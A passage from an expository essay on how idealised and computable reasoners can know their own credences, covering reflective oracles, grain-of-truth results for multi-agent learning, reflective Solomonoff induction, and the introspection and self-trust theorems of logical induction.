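Under the same assumption, an agent can endorse K if it is allowed to be wrong about itself. Let P be an agent from the original theorem, and let Q be certain of everything that is true when the new symbol stands for P's credences. Q takes the symbol to stand for its own credences, so it mistakes an accurate theory of P for a theory of itself. Since K is true of P, Q is certain of K. Q also believes that its credence in G is 1, because that is P's credence. But Q is certain that G is false, so its actual credence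 in G is 0.

An agent that satisfies the reflection principle can still be certain of many individual claims about its own reliability. Consider the claim "If my credence in rain is between 0.6 and 0.7, then I am more than 99% sure that it is between 0.59 and 0.71". If the agent gave positive credence to this claim being false, it would also give positive credence to "My credence in rain is between 0.6 and 0.7". By the converse rule, its credence really would be in that range, possibly at an endpoint. By the reflection principle, it would then be certain that its credence is between 0.59 and 0.71. Applying the principle again, it would be certain that it is more than 99% sure of this, so it would give zero credence to the claim being false, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for every sentence and every positive margin. The agent may still doubt the general rule that covers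 all sentences, because an agent that violates the Gaifman condition can be certain of every instance of a rule without being certain of the rule.

Some agents satisfy a weaker principle and are certain that they do. It requires only that an agent's average estimate of each of its credences equal the actual credence, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. By itself, the principle permits large errors. For example, an agent could have a credence of 0.5 in the 30% sentence W while thinking it equally likely that this credence is 0.1 or 0.9.

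An agent that is also certain that it satisfies the weaker principle cannot make this particular mistake. With a credence of 0.1 in W, it would give a credence of 0.9 to "My credence in W is at least 0.3", so its average estimate of that credence would be at least 0.27 instead of 0.1. The agent can work this out and rule out 0.1.

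## Answering at random exactly at the threshold

An agent that satisfies the open-interval principle can be unsure about a threshold only when its credence equals that threshold. A reflective oracle, which is an idealised device, applies a similar idea to programs. It answers threshold questions about programs that can consult the oracle itself, and it may answer at random when the probability in question equals the threshold. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device to study agents that reason about worlds containing themselves and each other.

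The oracle answers questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, and any credence that a program can approximate equals this probability for some program. For example, the rain program can generate a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and compare it with its credence in rain. It outputs 1 once it finds that the random number is smaller than the credence, and 0 once it finds that the number is larger. The comparison runs forever only if the two are equal, which has probability zero. The program therefore outputs 1 with a probability equal to its credence.

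### The rules for the oracle

A question to the oracle consists of a program M, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction p from 0 to 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
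- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any bias.

Random answers are independent of each other, even when a program repeats the same question.

A program can tell whether a probability is above or below a threshold if we accept either answer when the probability is within some margin of the threshold. With a reflective oracle, we need to accept either answer only when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

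Some programs may run forever, so the rules need an extra clause. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.5 and no if p is above 0.8, because adding the remaining 0.3 to the probability of outputting 1 would raise it only to 0.8. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows any answer between these values. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and requires the oracle to answer as if M output 1 with a single fixed probability q from 0.5 to 0.8.

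### A program that does the opposite

Let D be a program that queries the oracle on whether D outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. D outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

No fixed answer is correct. If the oracle always answers yes, D never outputs 1, so the correct answer is no. If it always answers no, D always outputs 1, so the correct answer is yes.

Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability r, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, then 1 − r is above 1/2 and the oracle has to answer yes every time, which would make r equal to 1. If r is above 1/2, the oracle has to answer no every time, which would make r equal to 0. So r must be 1/2. D then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin.

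D corresponds to the liar threshold sentence X, and the coin plays the same role as the vertical segment we added to the graph for X. If D instead queries the oracle about the threshold 0.3, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, and D outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the same numbers as for the 30% sentence.

For other programs, more than one answer satisfies the rules. Let C be a program that asks whether C outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. An oracle is correct about C if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers by flipping a fair coin. Two reflective oracles can therefore disagree about what a program will do, and each can be right about the programs that consult it.

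### Why the coin does not reveal equality

An agent can sometimes detect equality by asking the same question repeatedly. If the oracle answers both yes and no about a program that is certain to stop, the program's probability must be exactly p. But if all the answers agree, equality is still possible, because the oracle may give the same answer every time.

Repeating the question does not reliably reveal that a probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program asks the oracle 100 times whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if every answer is yes and 1 otherwise. Fixed answers are wrong for the same reason as before, so the program's probability of outputting 1 must be exactly 1/2. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the chance of 100 yeses is r^100, so r^100 = 1/2 and r is about 0.993. Every answer is therefore yes in half of all runs,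 although the probability is exactly at the threshold. With a million questions, r would be even closer to 1, and every answer would still be yes half the time.

No test that consults the oracle can reliably detect equality. Suppose a test always stopped and, for every program certain to stop, was more likely than not to answer correctly whether the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. We could then write a program N that asks the oracle whether the test, applied to N, answers "equal" with probability above 1/2. N outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and flips a fair coin if it answers no. The test would then be right about N with probability at most 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

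If N outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the test returns "equal" more than half the time, so the oracle returns yes and N always outputs 1. If N outputs 1 with any other probability, the test returns "equal" less than half the time, so the oracle returns no and N flips a fair coin, which makes the probability exactly 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so no such test exists.

A program with a reflective oracle can still find its own probability to any precision. Wyeth and colleagues describe a search that halves the range of possible values with each question. Suppose the probability is 5/8. The oracle answers yes when asked whether it is above 1/2 and no when asked whether it is above 3/4, so the value is between them. The next question is whether it is above 5/8, and the oracle may answer at random. Either answer leaves 5/8 as an endpoint of the remaining range, so later questions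 still close in on it.

The program does not need to run a copy of itself, so it avoids an endless chain of copies. It can print a name of its own credence, which is exact self-knowledge in the weakest sense, but it cannot reliably determine whether that credence exactly equals a threshold.

### Why reflective oracles exist

Fallenstein and colleagues again use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. A point now consists of two infinite lists of numbers from 0 to 1. The first list gives, for each question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The second gives, for each program M, a value v(M) that stands for the probability that M outputs 1.

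For each point, we then define the acceptable new points. The new probability of answering yes to the question about M and p must be 1 if v(M) is above p and 0 if v(M) is below p. If v(M) equals p, the new probability can be any number from 0 to 1.

To find the new value of M, we look one step ahead and treat whatever remains of the computation as another program.

- If M stops and outputs 1, its new value is 1, and if it stops and outputs 0, its new value is 0.
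- If M performs an ordinary step, its new value is the current value of the remaining program.
- If M flips a coin, its new value is the average of the values of the two possible remaining programs, weighted by their probabilities.
- If M consults the oracle, its new value is also a weighted average, with weights from the first list.

The conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold for much the same reasons as in the proof for open intervals. In particular, every number is acceptable at equality, so taking a limit can't violate a rule there.

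The theorem therefore gives a fixed point whose first list describes a reflective oracle. For a program that is certain to stop, the second list gives the true probability of outputting 1. A program that loops forever can have any value, because the rules only require its value to equal that of the remaining program, which also loops. This gives the oracle the freedom that the extra clause allows.

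### Approaching an oracle that no program can compute

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could approximate, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. We could then write a second program that does not consult the oracle. It approximates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question "Does the second program output 1 with a probability above 1/2?" It outputs 0 if the approximation is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

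This program flips no coins and always stops, so its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1. The oracle therefore has to answer the program's question with certainty, and an approximation to within 1/3 is enough to tell a certain yes from a certain no. The program then outputs the opposite answer, which makes the oracle wrong. D could not do this because it received only a single random answer, not the probability behind it.

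Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however. Leike and colleagues construct one by searching through finite tables. They list all questions in a fixed order. A table at stage k contains a proposed probability of answering yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2^-k.

A program can check such a table in finite time. It runs each of the programs in the first k questions for at most k steps, using the table to answer their oracle queries. It counts a run as having no output if the run doesn't finish, makes a query outside the table, or depends on the rounding. This gives lower bounds on each program's probabilities of outputting 1 and 0. The table fails if these bounds already require a definite yes or no and the table contains a different answer.

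If a table passes, the search extends it by one question and refines the rounding. If no extension passes, the search goes back to try another table. It never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass at every stage. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely many times. The tables therefore stop changing, one stage after another. Their limit is a reflective oracle, because any violation of the rules would show up after finitely many steps. But we can't tell when the search has returned to a stage for the last time.

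Leike and colleagues also show that no single program can solve the halting problem whichever reflective oracle it is given. If one could, then with the limit-computable oracle it could find out when the search had settled. It could then approximate the oracle's probabilities and do the opposite, as in the proof above.

Particular reflective oracles can contain much more information. They may assign any probability to a program that never stops, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that these choices can encode any assignment of probabilities to sequences. Some reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable.

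### Agents inside the worlds they model

Fallenstein and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build an agent whose model of the world is a program that can contain the agent itself. The agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u_0 and u_1 be the expected values of the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the agent's output is replaced by 0 or by 1. The agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

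(u_1 − u_0 + 1) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

In their example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If $20 has a value of 1 and $15 a value of 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is fine. They prove that the agent always takes a best action.

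The agent never divides by the probability of an action, so it avoids the division by zero in the $5 and $10 puzzle. However, the proof assumes that someone has supplied a program that always stops and describes what would happen under each action. *Embedded Agency* treats finding such a description as a large part of the problem.

The same world can contain several agents of this kind. For example, two players might each choose heads or tails, with the first winning if the choices match and the second winning if they differ. If either player's choice were predictable, the other would exploit it, and the predictable player would then want to change. The only stable outcome is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2, which the oracle's random answers make them do.

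Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents sharing a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every Nash equilibrium of the agents' game also arises from some reflective oracle. The agents need no special instruction to randomise, but the oracle they share determines in advance which equilibrium they play.

### Learning about players of equal power

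Those agents start with a correct model of each other. A more realistic agent has credences about the other players' strategies and updates them during the game. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if each gives positive credence to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet, because a best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. Leike and colleagues give an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose each player considers only strategies of cooperating until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defecting forever. The best response is always another strategy of this kind. But if the players also consider the strategy of copying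 the opponent's last move, the best response may be one they haven't considered.

Wyeth and colleagues consider all strategies that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy, and they prove that it also includes best responses to reasonable credences about the strategies in it. To compute these responses, players need the oracle to break ties, because approximations can never confirm that two actions are equally good.

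They prove that these players eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if each knows its own payoffs and sees the others' moves. In an unknown game, a player may never learn enough because it may consider exploration too dangerous. The proof for this case requires players who explore more, for example by picking a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by their credences, and acting on it for a while. With a suitable oracle, the players' strategies are limit-computable.

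The 2016 paper had already announced a solution. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, write that it did not formulate or prove the result entirely correctly for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. In the blog post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth describes the later paper as essentially a journal version that spells out what the earlier one left implicit.

The later paper also covers an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy, so it has credences about what it will do as well as about its environment. At each step it chooses the action with the best expected outcome, assuming that its later actions will follow its own predictions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program with the oracle can compute such a strategy, and that the agent gives this strategy positive credence, so its beliefs about itself do not rule out the truth. They do not prove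 that the agent ends up acting optimally. An earlier paper argued that it does, but they find gaps in that argument and fill only some of them.

All these results require the agents to share one reflective oracle. If one player's oracle always answers yes about program C and the other's always answers no, each will wrongly predict what C does when the other runs it. Wyeth and colleagues find the shared oracle hard to justify for separate players. The assumption seems much more natural to me for a single agent that predicts itself, since that agent only has to use the same oracle throughout.

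*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction further, with agents that have credences about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. An agent's own action can then be evidence about what others will do. For example, an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can conclude that if it cooperates, the copy probably will too, so it may cooperate. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect, because they consider only what their action causes.

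Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents approach a state in which each acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. An agent in this state may not do well by the standards of someone with correct beliefs. The researchers then use reflective oracles to construct agents that have a grain of truth while considering every computable universe.

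### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Self-prediction also matters for an agent that only forecasts. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits. It combines the forecasts of all programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. Because the method is itself uncomputable, its hypotheses about what is producing the data do not include a predictor like itself. Giving the programs an ordinary oracle, such as one for the halting problem, does not remove this limitation, because the best predictor for programs with that oracle needs a stronger oracle.

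With a reflective oracle, the best predictor can be one of its own hypotheses. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) starts from the construction by Wyeth and colleagues and studies what such a predictor can learn. If a program can compute a new hypothesis from the predictor's forecasts, the predictor already gives that hypothesis positive weight, so the hypothesis cannot outperform the predictor by more than a fixed total amount, however long the sequence.

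This helps with rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule, but Kusum proves that the reflective one learns it. The proof considers a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts elsewhere. If the predictor kept making substantial errors about the even bits, this hypothesis's advantage over it would grow without limit.

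The theorem also covers rules that only give computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. Let d_t be the distance between the predictor's forecast at step t and the range allowed by the rule, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule. If the data follow the rule, then

expected total of all d_t² ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, for example, the total is at most about 34.7, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is less than 3,500.

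Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts between 0.69 and 0.71, the long-run proportion of 1s on those occasions approaches that range. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range, because no program could compute a sharp cutoff.

The predictor considers every hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts. It remains open whether its forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis it considers, but Kusum constructs a modified predictor whose forecasts are. The modification stores the hypotheses' probabilities in the forecasts for sequences that begin with a run of 1s and then a 0, and it changes at most one forecast along any sequence.

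## A computable reasoner that knows its credences within a shrinking margin

No program can compute a reflective oracle, or the credences of a coherent agent that satisfies the open-interval principle. A logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction*, is an ordinary program that approaches this kind of self-knowledge over time. Each day it assigns credences to sentences of arithmetic, including sentences about its credences on that same day. (A "day" is a round of computation, and later rounds can take longer.) It becomes accurate about whether a given credence of its own is above or below a threshold, except when that credence is within a small margin of the threshold, and this margin shrinks towards zero.

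### Credences as prices

A logical inductor works alongside a second program that lists theorems. For example, by day n the second program might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The logical inductor should have sensible credences in sentences long before the second program lists them.

To define "sensible", Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. A share in sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner with a credence of 0.75 in A has to buy and sell shares in A at 75 cents. One traditional argument for the laws of probability starts from the premise that a rational agent's prices should never guarantee it a loss. A reasoner with limited time can't meet this standard, because anyone who knows a theorem it hasn't proved yet can buy shares in that theorem for less than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore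 require only that the reasoner withstand betting strategies that also run in limited time.

They call such a strategy a trader. On day n, a trader may take at most n³ steps, or some other fixed power of n, to write an order. The order is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's.

Many sentences remain undecided at any time, so a trader's shares in them have no definite value. We can work out what the shares would be worth under each assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if, over time, the possible values of the trader's net worth have a lower bound but no upper bound.

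Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked only $5. From that day on, its net worth grows by 50 cents a day, so it exploits the reasoner. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" is a theorem, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, the trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair pays at least $1.

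A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily credences that no trader exploits. Its credence in each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limits are coherent, so no program can approximate them to within a guaranteed error, and the daily credences are only successive guesses at them.

The daily credences also improve before proofs arrive. If a program can efficiently write out a list of theorems, the logical inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. This is because a trader could buy a share in one of these theorems whenever the price is below 99 cents, then wait for a proof before buying another. The trader would never risk more than $1 and would gain at least one cent each time, so if the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, its gains would have no limit.

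An earlier criterion that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in *Inductive Coherence* has the same consequence, but only for patterns that a program can write out without looking at the reasoner's credences. Traders can use the current prices in their orders, which lets them correct a reasoner that is wrong about its own credences.

### Why bets must vary continuously with prices

The liar threshold sentence now needs a date, so there is one for each day:

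X_n: "My credence in X_n on day n is below 1/2."

Suppose a trader could buy one share of X_n if the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. Like the bookmaker who knows an agent's credence in X, it would profit at every possible price, by at least 50 cents. If the rules allowed this trading strategy, no logical inductor could exist.

The rules therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader can still approximate the jump, for example by buying 100 · (0.5 − p) shares at price p, up to a limit of one share bought or sold. It then buys a full share at 49 cents or less and sells a full share at 51 cents or more. At exactly 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the reasoner can set that price without losing money.

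For a single sentence, if the trader's order varies continuously with the price, the reasoner can always set a price at which the trader cannot profit. If the trader buys at some prices and sells at others, it does neither at some price in between. If it buys at every price, the reasoner can charge $1, and if it sells at every price, the reasoner can pay $0.

*Defensive forecasting* had already proved a result of this kind for yes/no events such as rain. If a bettor announces a continuous strategy before each forecast, the forecaster can prevent the bettor's capital from ever growing, whatever the weather does. If the strategy may be discontinuous, the forecaster has to choose forecasts at random. Vovk showed in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) that the forecaster can find suitable random forecasts by first smoothing the bets. For a yes/no event, the forecaster needs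 to choose between at most two numbers. Randomness and continuity are therefore alternative ways to handle discontinuous bets, the first used by reflective oracles and the second by logical inductors.

### How the program sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by numbering all traders and combining more of them each day into one large trader. Each trader takes part with every possible budget, and the program scales down any order that could lose more than the budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 2^-(k+b).

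The program then needs prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and replaces any result below 0 or above 1 by 0 or 1. For example, if the trader would buy one share of X_n at 20 cents, the price becomes $1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain, whatever turns out to be true.

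These ideal prices may not be fractions, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars on day n. The combined trader's gains over all days total less than $1. If any individual trader could exploit the reasoner, the combined trader could too, so no individual trader can.

### A threshold test without a jump

A trader that wants to bet on the reasoner's own credences needs some way to test whether a price is above a threshold. An exact yes/no test would make its order jump. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a continuous indicator, which rises from 0 to 1 across a margin δ. For a price x and a threshold t,

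- Ind_δ(x > t) = 0 if x is at most t,
- Ind_δ(x > t) = (x − t)/δ if x is above t by at most δ,
- Ind_δ(x > t) = 1 if x is above t by more than δ.

The indicator for "below t" is the mirror image. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, the values are as follows.

| Price x | Is x above 0.5? | Ind(x > 0.5) | Ind(x < 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 0.495 | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | no | 0 | 0 |
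| 0.5025 | yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.505 | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.51 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | yes | 1 | 0 |

The indicator is never positive when the price is on the wrong side of the threshold. A trader that multiplies its order by the indicator therefore never bets on a false reading, although it bets less than a full share when the price is inside the margin.

Unlike the yes/no test, the indicator is also a computable function on the real numbers. With a margin of 0.01, an error of 0.0001 in x changes the indicator by at most 0.01. A program given a name for x can therefore compute the indicator to any precision by reading enough of the name.

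For an interval from a to b, the indicator is the smaller of Ind_δ(x > a) and Ind_δ(x < b).

### The introspection theorem

Let P_n(A) be the logical inductor's credence in A on day n. The theorem concerns a list of sentences A_1, A_2, A_3, ... that a program can write out efficiently, and the list may repeat a single sentence forever. Each day n also has an interval from a_n to b_n, whose endpoints a trader could compute from the prices under the usual rules, and a positive margin δ_n. The margins must approach 0 and be efficiently computable by a program, as 1/n is.

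Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are then positive errors ε_n, also approaching 0, such that on every day n:

1. If a_n + δ_n < P_n(A_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(A_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n.
2. If P_n(A_n) is at most a_n − δ_n or at least b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(A_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

For example, let every A_n be Goldbach's conjecture, let the interval run from 0.6 to 0.7, and let the margin be 1/n. On day 1,000 the margin is 0.001. If the credence in the conjecture is 0.65 that day, the credence in "My credence in Goldbach's conjecture today is between 0.6 and 0.7" is within ε_1000 of 1. If it is 0.59, the credence in the statement is below ε_1000. If it is 0.6005, the theorem does not constrain the credence in the statement that day, because 0.6005 is within 0.001 of 0.6. On day 10,000 the margin is only 0.0001, so the theorem would apply to the same value.

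Unlike the open-interval principle, the introspection theorem allows errors, but it applies to credences that a program actually prints.

The proof uses a trader that bets on the statement about the interval. Call this statement S_n, and let w_n be the indicator for the interval, applied to the price of A_n. The trader buys w_n shares of S_n. If the price of A_n lies inside the interval, S_n is true and the shares pay $1 each. If the price lies outside, w_n is 0 and the trader buys nothing. Its profit on day n is therefore always

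w_n · (1 − P_n(S_n)).

Such a trader can limit its risk by waiting for proofs, as in the earlier example. If the profit stayed above some fixed positive amount on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the reasoner, so the profit must approach 0. Whenever the price of A_n is more than δ_n inside the interval, w_n is 1, so the credence in S_n must be close to 1.

For the second part, the trader sells shares of S_n. It uses the indicators for "below a_n" and "above b_n" to decide how many, so it sells only when S_n is false. If the reasoner gave S_n a substantial credence on infinitely many days when the price of A_n was clearly outside the interval, the trader would make unlimited gains.

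### Why exact fractions do not remove the margin

A logical inductor's daily credences are exact fractions, so a program that has two of them can easily compare them. Why, then, does the theorem need a margin?

A logical inductor needs the margin only for its present-day credences. "My credence in A on day 100 was above 1/2" describes a computation that stops, so Peano arithmetic can prove or refute it. The logical inductor's credence in that statement therefore approaches 1 or 0 over time, even if its credence in A on day 100 was exactly 1/2. In this way it learns each of its past credences exactly, although this may take a long time.

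On day 100 itself, the program sets the price of A and the price of "My credence in A today is above 1/2" in the same search. To compute the final price of A before placing its order, a trader would have to run this search. But the search needs the trader's order as an input, so the trader would get stuck like a program that runs itself. The search may also take far longer than the trader's time limit. The trader therefore has to write its order as a function of prices that are not yet set, and this function has to be continuous so that suitable prices exist.

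If a sentence A has nothing to do with the program, the program could set its credence in A first and then its credence in the statement about that credence. For X_n, the program can't set either credence first, because X_n is equivalent to the statement about the program's credence in it.

### How the liar threshold sentence behaves

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credence in X_n on day n approaches 1/2. More generally, let p be a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let X_n be equivalent to "My credence in X_n on day n is below p". Then the credence in X_n on day n approaches p.

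Suppose p is 0.8. If the price of X_n is below 0.79 on infinitely many days, X_n is true on those days, and a trader that buys with the indicator for "below 0.8" gains at least 21 cents per share once the margin is smaller than 0.01. If the price is above 0.81 on infinitely many days, X_n is false on those days, and a trader that sells gains at least 81 cents per share. Neither can happen, so the price approaches 0.8.

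The same argument works with any margin that a program can compute efficiently, such as 2^-n, so from some day on, the price of X_n is always within 2^-n of 0.8. The price can't stay at exactly 0.8, though, because X_n would then be false every day. A trader could sell one share at a time, wait for each to prove worthless, and gain 80 cents every time.

The price has to be slightly below 0.8 on some days and slightly above it, or equal to it, on others. To every trader, X_n looks about 80% likely to be true. If it looked more likely, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely, they would sell. The proportion of true sentences among X_1, ..., X_n also keeps returning to values near 0.8, though Garrabrant and colleagues do not show that it settles there.

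A logical inductor's credence on day n is a definite fraction, so it does not need infinitesimals here, unlike the agent with the 30% sentence. Anyone who recomputes the day's prices can see whether X_n was true. The credence differs from the threshold by too little for traders to use while they are still placing their bets.

### Trusting a later credence

An agent that plans ahead also needs to estimate its future credences. A logical inductor can estimate any quantity Y between 0 and 1 by averaging its credences in threshold statements. On day 10, its estimate of Y is the average of its credences in "Y > 0", "Y > 0.1" and so on up to "Y > 0.9". On day 100 it uses a hundred thresholds, so the estimate can be more precise.

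Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the logical inductor's credence in A_n on day n gets ever closer to its estimate of that credence. It also gets closer to its estimate of its credence in A_n on a later day, such as day 2n or day 2^n. A logical inductor that has learned this pattern doesn't have a low credence in a sentence while expecting to raise it tomorrow.

Their self-trust theorem adds that high future credences count as evidence. Fix a later day for each n, a threshold p_n and a positive margin δ_n. Let I_n be the indicator Ind_δ(later credence in A_n > p_n), with margin δ_n, and count A_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, apart from an error that approaches 0,

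estimate of (A_n · I_n) ≥ p_n · estimate of I_n.

If we divide both sides by the estimate of I_n, we find roughly that the logical inductor's present credence, on the supposition that its later credence will be above 0.95, is at least 0.95. This resembles the local trust that the listener placed in the forecaster Alice. The division is safe only if the estimate of I_n stays well above 0, because a tiny error can change the ratio completely when the logical inductor considers a high later credence almost impossible.

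The theorem would be false if I_n were replaced with a yes/no test. Let Y_n be the sentence "My credence in Y_n on day 2n will be below 1/2". On day n, the credence in Y_n is about 1/2, and so is the credence that the later credence will be at least 1/2. But Y_n is false if the later credence is at least 1/2, so the credence in "Y_n is true, and my later credence in it is at least 1/2" approaches 0 as n grows. With a yes/no test, the theorem would require this credence to be at least about 1/2 times 1/2, or 0.25.

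The continuous indicator avoids this. The later credence in Y_n will be extremely close to 1/2, so with a margin of 0.01 the indicator for "above 1/2" will be almost 0, and so will both sides of the inequality. Van Fraassen's Reflection does not avoid it. On the supposition that the later credence in Y_n will be exactly 1/2, Reflection requires a credence of 1/2 in Y_n, but the logical inductor should be almost certain that Y_n is false.

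### How much the guarantees are worth

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. For example, we could set every credence to 0 on day 23, or replace the credences with random fractions for the first trillion days. So from the fact that a program is a logical inductor, we can't infer whether it is right about its own credences today.

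No program can compute a general guaranteed rate of improvement, though one would be useful. Suppose a program could take any sentence A and error ε and compute a day after which, if A is a theorem, the credence in A is always above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether A is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of A. The other looks for an error ε and a day after the computed one on which the credence in A is 1 − ε or lower, which would show that A is not a theorem. One of the searches must succeed, because a logical inductor's credence in a sentence without a proof converges to a number below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic.

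That result covers all theorems, and it leaves open whether statements about the program's own credences have a better rate. The construction does limit how much each trader can win. Its combined trader gains less than $1, and the other traders' losses can offset at most $2 of anyone's winnings, so trader k with a budget of b dollars can never be worth more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. Even if the trader that corrects a particular mistake were number 20 on the list, with a budget of $1, this limit would be about $6.3 million. At a gain of one cent per mistake, that would allow over 600 million profitable bets against the reasoner before it had to improve. The limit also does not determine when these bets would occur.

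A user may also want to know why the program has a certain credence. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction, which relies on methods that have done well so far, with estimates based on arguments about the specific quantity being estimated. A logical inductor's accuracy about itself likewise comes from a record of successful bets. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that its way of updating beliefs is not very transparent.

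Researchers use logical inductors mainly as a theoretical model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents them as one precise account of how an agent could predict what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof. Logical inductors do not choose actions or which questions to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a related criterion for agents that do act. Such an agent must keep testing every efficient hypothesis about how to obtain rewards and follow those that yield the rewards they predict.

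Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. To find each day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another. Ten sentences priced in whole cents already allow 101^10 possible lists, or about 10^20, and the search has to become more precise every day.

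## Finding credences that remain correct once adopted

A logical inductor sets its prices each day by searching for numbers that stay nearly correct once it adopts them. Any agent whose credences affect what they are about faces a similar task. If f(c) is the credence that would be correct after the agent adopts c, the agent needs a fixed point, where f(c) = c. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists if f is continuous, but doesn't provide a method for finding it. There may also be several fixed points, in which case something has to determine which one the agent adopts.

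### A single credence

In the earlier example, a climber's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his confidence. Suppose now that a light wind adds a tiny amount s to that chance, with s negative for a headwind, and that the chance always stays between 1/3 and 2/3. Then f(c) is 1/3 if c + s is below 1/3, 2/3 if c + s is above 2/3, and c + s otherwise.

- If s is positive, the only fixed point is 2/3, because at any lower credence his chance is higher than his credence.
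- If s is negative, the only fixed point is 1/3.
- If s is 0, every number from 1/3 to 2/3 is a fixed point.

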